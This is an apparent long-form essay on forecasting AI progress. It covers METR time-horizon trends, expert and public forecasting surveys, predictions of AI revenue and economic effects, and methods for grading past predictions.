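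Growth rates are more reliable than levels because many errors cancel out. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time wouldn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

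Errors that grow with task length could bias the trend in either direction. METR thinks it has probably overestimated how long most of its longest tasks take, which would make recent growth look too fast. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would be too short for a typical expert and would make recent growth look too slow.

### Whether the trend will bend

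LEAP's forecasts show how much this judgment matters. The median expert forecast that the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling about every seven months, almost exactly METR's long-run rate. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert didn't expect an AI system to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more until 2030, which implies a doubling time of more than two years from 2027 onward.

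The comparison is rough, since the two medians may come from different people and "eight hours or more" includes tasks much longer than eight hours. Even so, many of the experts must have expected either a sharp slowdown or an obstacle specific to long tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Since the three groups had given almost the same forecast for the end of 2026, they disagreed mainly about whether the trend would last.

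In late 2025, the panel's median expert also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, forecasting a best score of 14% on its hard section in 2026. GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030. The institute had found similar underestimates in earlier forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. Some panelists expected much faster progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, and the top quarter of superforecasters forecast at least 60% by 2030.

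This miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the test was small. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had solved one problem each. A forecast of 14% meant solving about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI systems had solved collectively. A forecaster who had checked the number of problems could have expected large jumps and given a wider range.

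The case for a slowdown is that some causes of recent growth can't continue at the same pace. For example, developers have moved a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning. Once that share is large, further gains have to come from buying more computing power or using it better.

Progress may speed up because AI now helps to develop AI. Lifland and colleagues, who shortened their own forecasts in response, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR wouldn't be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. A forecaster who accepted the central estimate might halve the long-run doubling time, from 7 months to 3.5. But she shouldn't also halve a doubling time measured over the past year, because that figure already includes at least some of the acceleration.

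Cotra gives a different reason why horizons could grow faster than exponentially. Nobody can usefully divide one bug fix among several people, but a project that would take one person a year is usually a collection of smaller jobs. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and split a large project into pieces for the others. Their measured horizon might then jump from weeks to years without a similar jump in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might take two months.

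### What will be tested and published

Cotra's January question was about the longest horizon that METR would report, so she also had to consider what METR would be able to measure. Its tests at the time had no task longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a system passes nearly all the longest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is longer than those tasks, but not how much longer.

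In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could say only that the results fitted a "roughly on-trend" advance. Cotra had anticipated this problem in January, when her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, which she thought would be about 40 hours in reality. Her later guess of more than 100 hours was explicitly about what METR would find if it could measure horizons that long. With an unchanged test, METR might not have been able to check either forecast.

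METR also doesn't test every model. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. A system released in December may therefore have no result by the end of the year. The timing of single releases matters too, because the formula produces a smooth curve but the record rises in steps. The Mythos Preview result alone raised the 80% record by most of the amount that LEAP's median expert had expected by the end of December.

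METR replaced its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update, and the paper's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

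If that is a 50% horizon and a working week is 40 hours, the result almost exactly matches the four-month projection from January. It is also close to Cotra's 80th percentile and less than half of her March guess. Her first forecast was too low, as she said, but she may have overcorrected. The comparison is approximate because METR changed the tasks. Its January revision had raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57%, although neither model had changed.

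The next table begins with the slowest of the three projections and changes one step at a time. The second row uses a β of 0.6.

| Change | Projection after 12 months |
|---|---|
| None (50% horizon, start of 4 h 49 min, doubling every 7 months) | 16 hours |
| Measure the 80% horizon instead | 1.6 hours |
| Start from 5 h 20 min, METR's revised figure for the same model | 17.5 hours |
| Double every 4 months | 39 hours |
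| Double every 7 months at first, then every 3.5 months after six months | 29 hours |
| Count only models released at least three months before the deadline | 12 hours |

The choice of measure causes the largest differences between forecasts, but a question that clearly specifies the measure removes them. The growth rate and any bend in the trend are harder to settle in advance, and forecasters who disagree about both can make very different predictions.

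### The case against extrapolation

Critics object first that the tasks are narrow. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for often sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading. It says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that AI systems do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

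METR answers that time horizons may grow at similar rates in other kinds of work even if their lengths differ. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less robust data for many of the benchmarks. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. If the growth rates are the same, a field with shorter horizons will reach the same lengths later. A field with horizons 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is almost four years if horizons double every seven months and a little over two years if they double every four months.

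The strongest evidence against that answer comes from data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own work, which Naam (2026) analyzed in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimated that the METR trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by 1 September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gap fell to 33 times. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied.

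A fixed 33-fold gap would mean a delay of 20 months to three years, but a widening gap means that the benchmark's growth rate doesn't carry over to real work. Naam's figures cover only four months, and he inferred the METR horizons from the Epoch index instead of measuring them. He also acknowledges that some real requests may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of them, AI would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon could be tiny even if it did long tasks well. These problems could explain much of the gap's size, but they explain the slower growth less well, unless employees also gave AI harder work as it improved.

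Another objection is that developers may tune their models to the test. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changed the horizons of most other models by only 5–10%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. A company's assurance is weak evidence by itself, but METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the public machine-learning research tasks behind most of the difference. The model also does well on similar problems elsewhere.

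Developers can also train models in ways that favor METR's tasks without ever seeing them. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for all of METR's original tasks. Training on other checkable work would therefore raise the horizon faster than it raised other abilities. The November results support this. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, welcomed the broader tests and said the shortfall didn't surprise him. Forecasters can still extend the trend for checkable tasks, but they need separate evidence for work that depends on judgment.

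Finally, extrapolation fails if the trend breaks. METR says an exponential fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which would rise to infinity at a fixed date). It rejects an S-shaped curve because the data show no slowdown, but admits that the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. The data therefore can't rule out a later slowdown.

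Measuring tasks by how long they take people may also have made past growth look faster than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best systems made the easier gain between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reached an hour. A forecaster who used the growth rate from those years should have expected a slowdown afterward.

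The slowdown didn't come. Over the next year, the longest time horizon rose from one hour to 12, doubling about every 3.3 months. Even with the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6, it doubled about every four months, on tasks well beyond the easy range.

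## Why predicting test scores differs from predicting effects

Even a perfect projection of time horizons wouldn't be enough to predict how much money AI companies will make or how many people will have jobs. AI Digest's survey for 2025 included five questions about benchmark scores and six about risk, revenue and public opinion, so we can compare how well the same group forecast each. The respondents did well on the benchmarks but had a mixed record on the other questions, and they were wrong about revenue by almost a factor of two.

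### The 2025 survey

Several prominent researchers, including Cotra, shared their own forecasts, and Binksmith and colleagues think this may have brought some of the researchers' followers to the survey. Few of the 421 respondents had worked in AI for long, but some were strong forecasters. According to Epoch AI, Cotra finished third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top in forecasting, finished 14th.

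Half of the respondents expected human-level AI in 2030 or earlier, and 90% expected it in 2040 or earlier. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes the milestone as machines doing every task, but the question that Binksmith and colleagues print is about "every cognitive task". A respondent could therefore answer 2030 without expecting robots to do physical work such as plumbing by then.

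| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

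On RE-Bench, an AI system scores 0 if it matches the performance of the code it starts with and 1 if it matches an expert's reference solution, so it can score above 1 by doing better than the expert.

These are good forecasts for a year in which three of the five scores more than doubled, although the FrontierMath result was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. About a third of the ranked forecasters had already answered, and their median was below 24%, so it was out of date before 2025 began. Those who answered later guessed slightly too high. The combined median was between the two groups' forecasts and almost exactly matched the outcome.

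Some of the outcomes are also less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks a rival model might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the December score is not quite for the same test that respondents were forecasting. On SWE-bench Verified, many respondents expected scores to reach about 90%, where benchmarks tend to run out of solvable problems. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, but no single model solved that many.

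The one clear miss was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions that took the fastest human team from two minutes to 25 hours. Epoch AI read the explanations a few dozen respondents left and found two likely causes. Some respondents said the tasks were hard without working out what the recent trend implied. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company ran.

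The starting value for Cybench was also wrong. The organizers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%. The outdated figure could therefore account for half of the 20-point miss.

### Risk, revenue and public concern

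OpenAI rated its models' potential for harm in four areas, on a scale from low to critical. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
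| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |

The weapons question is the only apparent miss, and a mild one, since events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. Respondents doubted that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 could. Resolving the question took some interpretation because OpenAI changed how it measured these risks in April 2025. In May the organizers expected to void the question, but they later counted it as a yes.

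These ratings fall between a benchmark and an effect because they describe what a model could help somebody do, whether or not anybody has done it.

Revenue is a real-world effect, because it depends on customers deciding to pay. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, which for a fast-growing company is much more than it earned over the past year. Cotra, who forecast $17 billion, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had misread the question as asking about revenue for the whole year. She doesn't think this explains her low forecast, because she made it by multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was already annualized, by a growth rate.

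The $4.7 billion baseline was also out of date, since most of it was OpenAI's revenue rate for August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the real total was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct baseline. By that calculation, the outdated baseline explains about two-fifths of the miss, and underestimated growth explains the rest. Many of the respondents who gave reasons assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it rose about 4.8 times.

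They made the opposite mistake about public concern, overestimating it. Gallup polls regularly ask Americans to name the country's most important problem. At the end of 2024, fewer than 0.5% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for a year later was 2%, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. A few forecasters expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and worries about AI safety would get the public's attention. People who think about AI all day may easily overestimate how much everyone else does.

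Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 86–87% of the ranges contained it, so those respondents were slightly too cautious. The figure was 77% for FrontierMath, 73% for public concern and 70% for Cybench, but only 58% for revenue. Each percentage depends on a single outcome, so one surprising year can make a whole group look overconfident. Still, most of the respondents who misjudged revenue were too confident in their forecasts.

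### Agreeing on scores and disagreeing about AGI

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was noticeably more accurate. On the research-related benchmarks, individual accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. The early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

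The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, pointed out that forecasters with a median date of 2030 had been about right on benchmarks. It suggested that, naively, this would mean human-level AI is roughly on track for 2030. But respondents with later dates were also about right on benchmarks, so the same reasoning would support their dates equally well.

People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive because they differ on what the scores measure. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress counts as progress toward AGI. For example, RE-Bench is meant to track the automation of AI research, but its problems are well defined,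 give quick feedback and involve few tasks at once. Real research can involve millions of lines of code and several projects that compete for attention. Someone who thinks such messy work makes up most of the job can forecast a record score without changing her AGI date.

Epoch AI also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming impressive as fast as people with short AGI timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The benchmark results fit his view well, but revenue doesn't, since even a group with very short timelines badly underestimated what customers would spend. Spending is an imperfect measure of usefulness, though, because a company can buy AI tools for a year before finding out whether they help.

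### The 2026 survey

The organizers repeated the exercise for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. They kept questions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion and added "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the people who use it. Uplift is closer to an effect than a test score is. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives uplift the most weight of three measures in its own forecasts, partly because it's clearer what level of uplift would correspond to fully automated coding, though time horizons are easier to measure.

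Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, hosts copies of several of the questions. Its prices show what a crowd similar to the survey's respondents expected. On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders put the chance of a doubling time under four and a half months at 70% early in the year. The answer depends on a line fitted through the record-setting models of the preceding 12 months, so one outlier in December would matter less than it would in a question about the longest horizon. The doubling time of about 3.6 months that Faisal reported for METR's new tests would be close to the middle of the traders' range, if Lifland accepts the new tests as comparable with the old ones.

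In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* put the chance of a general capability score of 170 or more at 62%. Cotra's January median was slightly lower, at 169.

Public opinion is harder to measure because polls differ even on whether it is favorable. The survey uses a YouGov poll of whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The previous net result was minus 11 percentage points, and in April traders on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gave an 86% chance that the net result would still be negative. Cotra based her forecast on a different poll, in which optimists outnumbered pessimists by about four points, and she expected little change.

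Revenue is again ahead of most forecasts. Cotra's median for the three companies in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. Todd's figures show that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, more than three times the previous December's total for all three. The companies had planned for less. Epoch AI cites investor reporting that OpenAI had budgeted for revenue to grow about 2.2 times over the whole year and Anthropic for four times at most. The combined total mixes two accounting methods. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains. A forecaster could predict customers' spending perfectly and still miss the reported figure if one company changed its accounting.

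### What economists expect from capable AI

Most of the public argument is about growth and jobs rather than AI companies' revenue. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the group invited, and only two came from the list of especially well-known economists. Correcting for experience and region made the economists' forecasts of labor force participation noticeably more extreme and their growth forecasts somewhat more conservative.

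Participants first considered three scenarios for AI in 2030, similar to LEAP's. In the moderate one, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Participants then made overall forecasts for the economy, as well as separate forecasts assuming each scenario came true. The table gives the economists' median forecasts overall and for the rapid scenario.

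| Measure | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in output per hour | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |

The growth rates for GDP and total factor productivity are five-year averages. Total factor productivity is the part of growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, so it's the usual place to look for the effect of a new technology. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

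The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet their overall growth forecast is only 0.1 percentage points above the recent average. It is still more optimistic than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are close to 2%. Even the rapid scenario adds only about one percentage point a year, though that would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than the overall forecast implies. The United States grew faster than in the rapid scenario from 1951 to 1973, at about 4% a year, without machines that could outperform all humans.

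Employment changes more, since labor force participation of 55% would be far below anything since the 1960s. Karger and colleagues compare it with the slow scenario, in which participation still falls to 59.2% as the population ages, and attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to the difference. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would differ from a slow one in other ways too. The economists forecast unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario in 2050, which is consistent with low participation because people who give up looking for work leave the labor force and no longer count as unemployed.

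| Median forecast for 2050, rapid scenario | GDP growth | Labor force participation |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The AI experts expected more growth than the economists, but far less than the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed. The economists were very unsure about growth in the rapid scenario, and their typical 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

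Participants saw charts of past growth and employment while they answered, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled forecasts toward the historical figures. This is one reason to treat the medians carefully. The worry is reasonable because a starting figure only four months old contributed to the error in the AI Digest survey's revenue forecast.

### Whether they disagree about AI or about the economy

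In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this with the variance formula that LEAP's researchers use, extended to separate scenarios as well as forecasters. For the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, the formula splits the variance into four parts.

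| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, and 16.4% comes from disagreement between forecasters. About 98% of that disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect growth, and only about 2% is about how capable AI will be. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement accounts for 40% of the variance, and almost all of it is also about AI's effects.

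A rough calculation shows why the capability share is so small. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario less than about 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to annual growth, the difference between those two probabilities changes an overall forecast by about 0.13 percentage points. But the middle half of the economists' overall forecasts runs from 2% to 3%, a spread of one percentage point, so most of that spread must come from something else.

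The 98-to-2 split probably overstates how much of the disagreement is about effects. Participants gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so the calculation lumps slow and moderate progress together, which hides the economists' largest disagreement about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Their median growth forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate, so moving 43 points of probability from slow to moderate raises expected growth by about a quarter of a percentage point. The calculation counts this difference as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues also note that two people who assume "rapid" progress may picture different AI systems. Neither problem reverses the finding, since a quarter of a point is small compared with the full spread of growth forecasts.

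Other evidence in the study supports this. When LEAP's panel answered similar questions in February 2026, its members thought rapid progress was more likely than the study's participants had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. The economists' views on which occupations would grow by 2030 showed no relationship to a standard measure of how much of each occupation's work language models could speed up.

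Cunningham may still be right about the people furthest apart. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach GDP growth of 18% a year. Karger and colleagues think such views are partly compatible, because the skeptics and the optimists accept similar economic theory but assume very different AI capabilities. If very capable AI would lift annual growth from 2% to 18%, raising its probability from 7% to 20% would add about two percentage points to expected annual growth. Disagreement about AI among the surveyed economists made little difference to their growth forecasts because most of them thought that even the best AI would change growth only modestly.

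### The steps from capability to effect

Before AI that scores well on tests can change the economy, it has to be reliable enough to trust and cheap enough to use. Companies have to adopt it and reorganize around it, and regulators have to allow it. Disagreements about these five steps compound. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI could do half of an office's work. The optimist thinks four-fifths of the work that reaches each step will get past it, and the pessimist thinks half will. The optimist will expect AI to end up doing 16% of the office's work, and the pessimist less than 2%.

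People who follow AI closely disagree most about reliability. In August 2026 Cotra checked ten of her January predictions, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, and several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But she couldn't tell whether AI could yet organize a child's birthday party from start to finish, although it seemed to have all the component abilities, and it was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She attributed this to weak reliability and judgment. These matter more in planning an event than in proving a theorem, because an AI can fail at a proof 50 times before succeeding, while giving a caterer the wrong date even once causes a problem. Acemoglu's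 estimate is low partly because he thinks many of the tasks that AI could affect can't yet be reliably automated.

There is less disagreement about cost. In the AI Digest survey, a score counts only if the AI system's computing costs no more than paying a person to do the same work, so the benchmark forecasts already account for cost. Cotra thinks the exact limit rarely matters, because AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it very cheaply. The birthday party may be an exception, because she suspects AI might manage it for someone willing to spend more on setup and computing than the party is worth.

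Karger and colleagues counted an ability toward a scenario only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as a person. This definition removed most of the dispute about reliability and cost, so their economists' disagreements about effects were mostly about the later steps.

Estimates of AI adoption are much higher when they count businesses than when they count working hours. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which reports surveys of senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, found that 69% of businesses use AI. That figure includes businesses that use it only occasionally, and the most common uses include generating text. Karger and colleagues gave participants an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of US working hours in 2024. The median economist expected about 10% in 2030, and only 24% even if progress is so rapid that AI can outperform people at most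 tasks. LEAP's experts, who weren't assuming rapid progress, forecast 18% for the same year.

The economists expected modest growth mainly because companies would have to reorganize and adoption would be slow and uneven. Many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Companies have to retrain staff, replace equipment and learn which parts of a process to change, and for a while this can cost more than it brings in. Karger and colleagues also examined the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts. These fast forecasters tended to expect AI to make major scientific and technological breakthroughs before 2030, and thought the gains would outweigh any obstacles. Such breakthroughs could avoid part of the delay, because a better battery can raise output without every office changing how it works. But the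 battery still has to be manufactured, and slow forecasters stressed that power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build.

Forecasters dispute regulation less openly. Economists in the study differed over how institutions and regulators would respond, and the researchers had reminded everyone that rules and social norms could delay the use of a capable system. Regulation matters most where approval is deliberately slow, as LEAP's skeptics argued about new drugs. A forecaster who expects fast progress can reply that much office software needs no approval.

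AI can also have real effects that don't appear in economic statistics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion the year before. GDP mostly counts what people buy, and most of these tools are free or nearly free. A forecaster who predicted that AI would help millions of people with their homework and tax forms could be right even if GDP growth didn't change.

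### US productivity and jobs so far

The national figures that Karger and colleagues use as baselines look ordinary. From 2021 to 2025, GDP grew by an average of 2.39% a year, output per hour by 1.94% and total factor productivity by 0.97%. In November 2026, the AI100 panel still saw no sign of AI in national statistics. This fits the economists' overall forecasts, but it is only weak evidence against the rapid scenario, which describes what AI can do by 2030 rather than what it has already done.

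The AI industry's small size relative to the economy is another reason not to expect much economic effect yet. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. The $100 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic reached in July is about a third of 1% of that, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Forecasters could therefore misjudge AI revenue badly without being far off on GDP.

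Labor force participation fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The median economist expected it to reach 61% by the start of 2030, so it has fallen faster than a steady decline to that level would require. But 13 months is a short period, and the population is aging regardless of AI.

Studies of exposed workers are harder to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite research showing that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, although wages there haven't fallen. Another study found the overall mix of occupations broadly stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment has dropped in exposed occupations, and Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark. However, the Danish declines weren't strongly linked to whether employers had adopted generative AI. This weakens the case that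 AI directly caused them, though a company might stop hiring beginners because it expects to adopt AI later.

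## How past predictions are graded

Nobody can score the economists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050 yet, but several groups have graded shorter-term predictions about AI. Some publish a list of statements and later mark each one as right, partly right or wrong. Others collect probabilities and score them with a formula. A marked list is easier to follow, but the marks don't reflect how likely forecasters thought each outcome was, and forecasters often mark their own predictions.

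### Hits, partials and misses

In October 2026 the State of AI Report graded its ten predictions from the previous year as two hits, five partials and three misses. One hit was the prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the US labs on a major leaderboard. The scorecard cites Kimi K3, which reached first place on a web development leaderboard in July, and notes that this wasn't a lead in AI overall. One miss was the prediction that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion. The report could not establish either figure.

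A prediction with several conditions is a hit only if all of them come true. The editors graded as partial a prediction that opposition to data centers would spread widely across the United States and sway certain elections in 2026. Opposition did become a campaign issue, and critics of data centers won primaries. But the editors published their grades a month before the November elections, so they couldn't judge whether opposition swayed them. They will have a similar problem grading "AGI 2027".

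A detailed prediction is much less likely to be a hit than it sounds, because every condition must be met. Suppose a forecaster thinks a backlash is 80% likely and would have a 30% chance of swaying an election. If she predicts both, she has a 24% chance of a hit, a 56% chance of a partial and a 20% chance of a miss. If she predicts only the backlash, she has an 80% chance of a hit, but the claim is less interesting.

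Since 2018 the editors have graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if partials get half credit. A forecaster could exploit half credit by making predictions that each combine something nearly certain with something that won't happen. Ten such predictions would score 50%, even though none had fully come true.

Giving half credit for predictions graded as partial makes the State of AI Report's latest results look much better, though this doesn't seem deliberate. With half credit, its score fell from 60% for the 2024 predictions to 45% for the 2025 predictions. Counting only fully correct predictions, it fell from 50% to 20%. The year-by-year table on the report's accuracy page gives only the half-credit percentages. The report's *The Calls We Got Right* also lists the data center prediction first, although the entry says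 that its grade was partial.

The editors' standard is to grade a result as a partial if it approaches a threshold without crossing it, but they have not always followed it. In 2021 they predicted that small models would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They graded this a hit, citing a model that scored 89.53% against a target of 90.88% and used about a fifth of the parameters. They also say they never edit a prediction's wording after publication. But according to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened a prediction about a large AI company acquiring a chip company so that building one would also count, and that prediction was graded a hit. Readers can find these problems only because the editors publish a reason for every grade, which few other forecasters do.

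Easy predictions can also inflate a record, though four that the editors got right raised their share of full hits only from 45% to 48%. In 2019 they predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. The other three predictions were that Nvidia wouldn't complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, that rivals wouldn't weaken Nvidia's position, and that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments.

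A hit rate means little unless readers know how hard the predictions were. A skeptic who denied all ten of the 2025 predictions would have been right about eight of them, because most specific and unusual events don't happen. One edition has an outside measure of difficulty. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 forecasters estimated how many of that year's eight predictions the editors would later count as true. Their median estimate was four and the editors counted five, a difference that could easily be luck.

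### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule removes the need for partials, because the forecaster states a probability in advance and the event then either happens or doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

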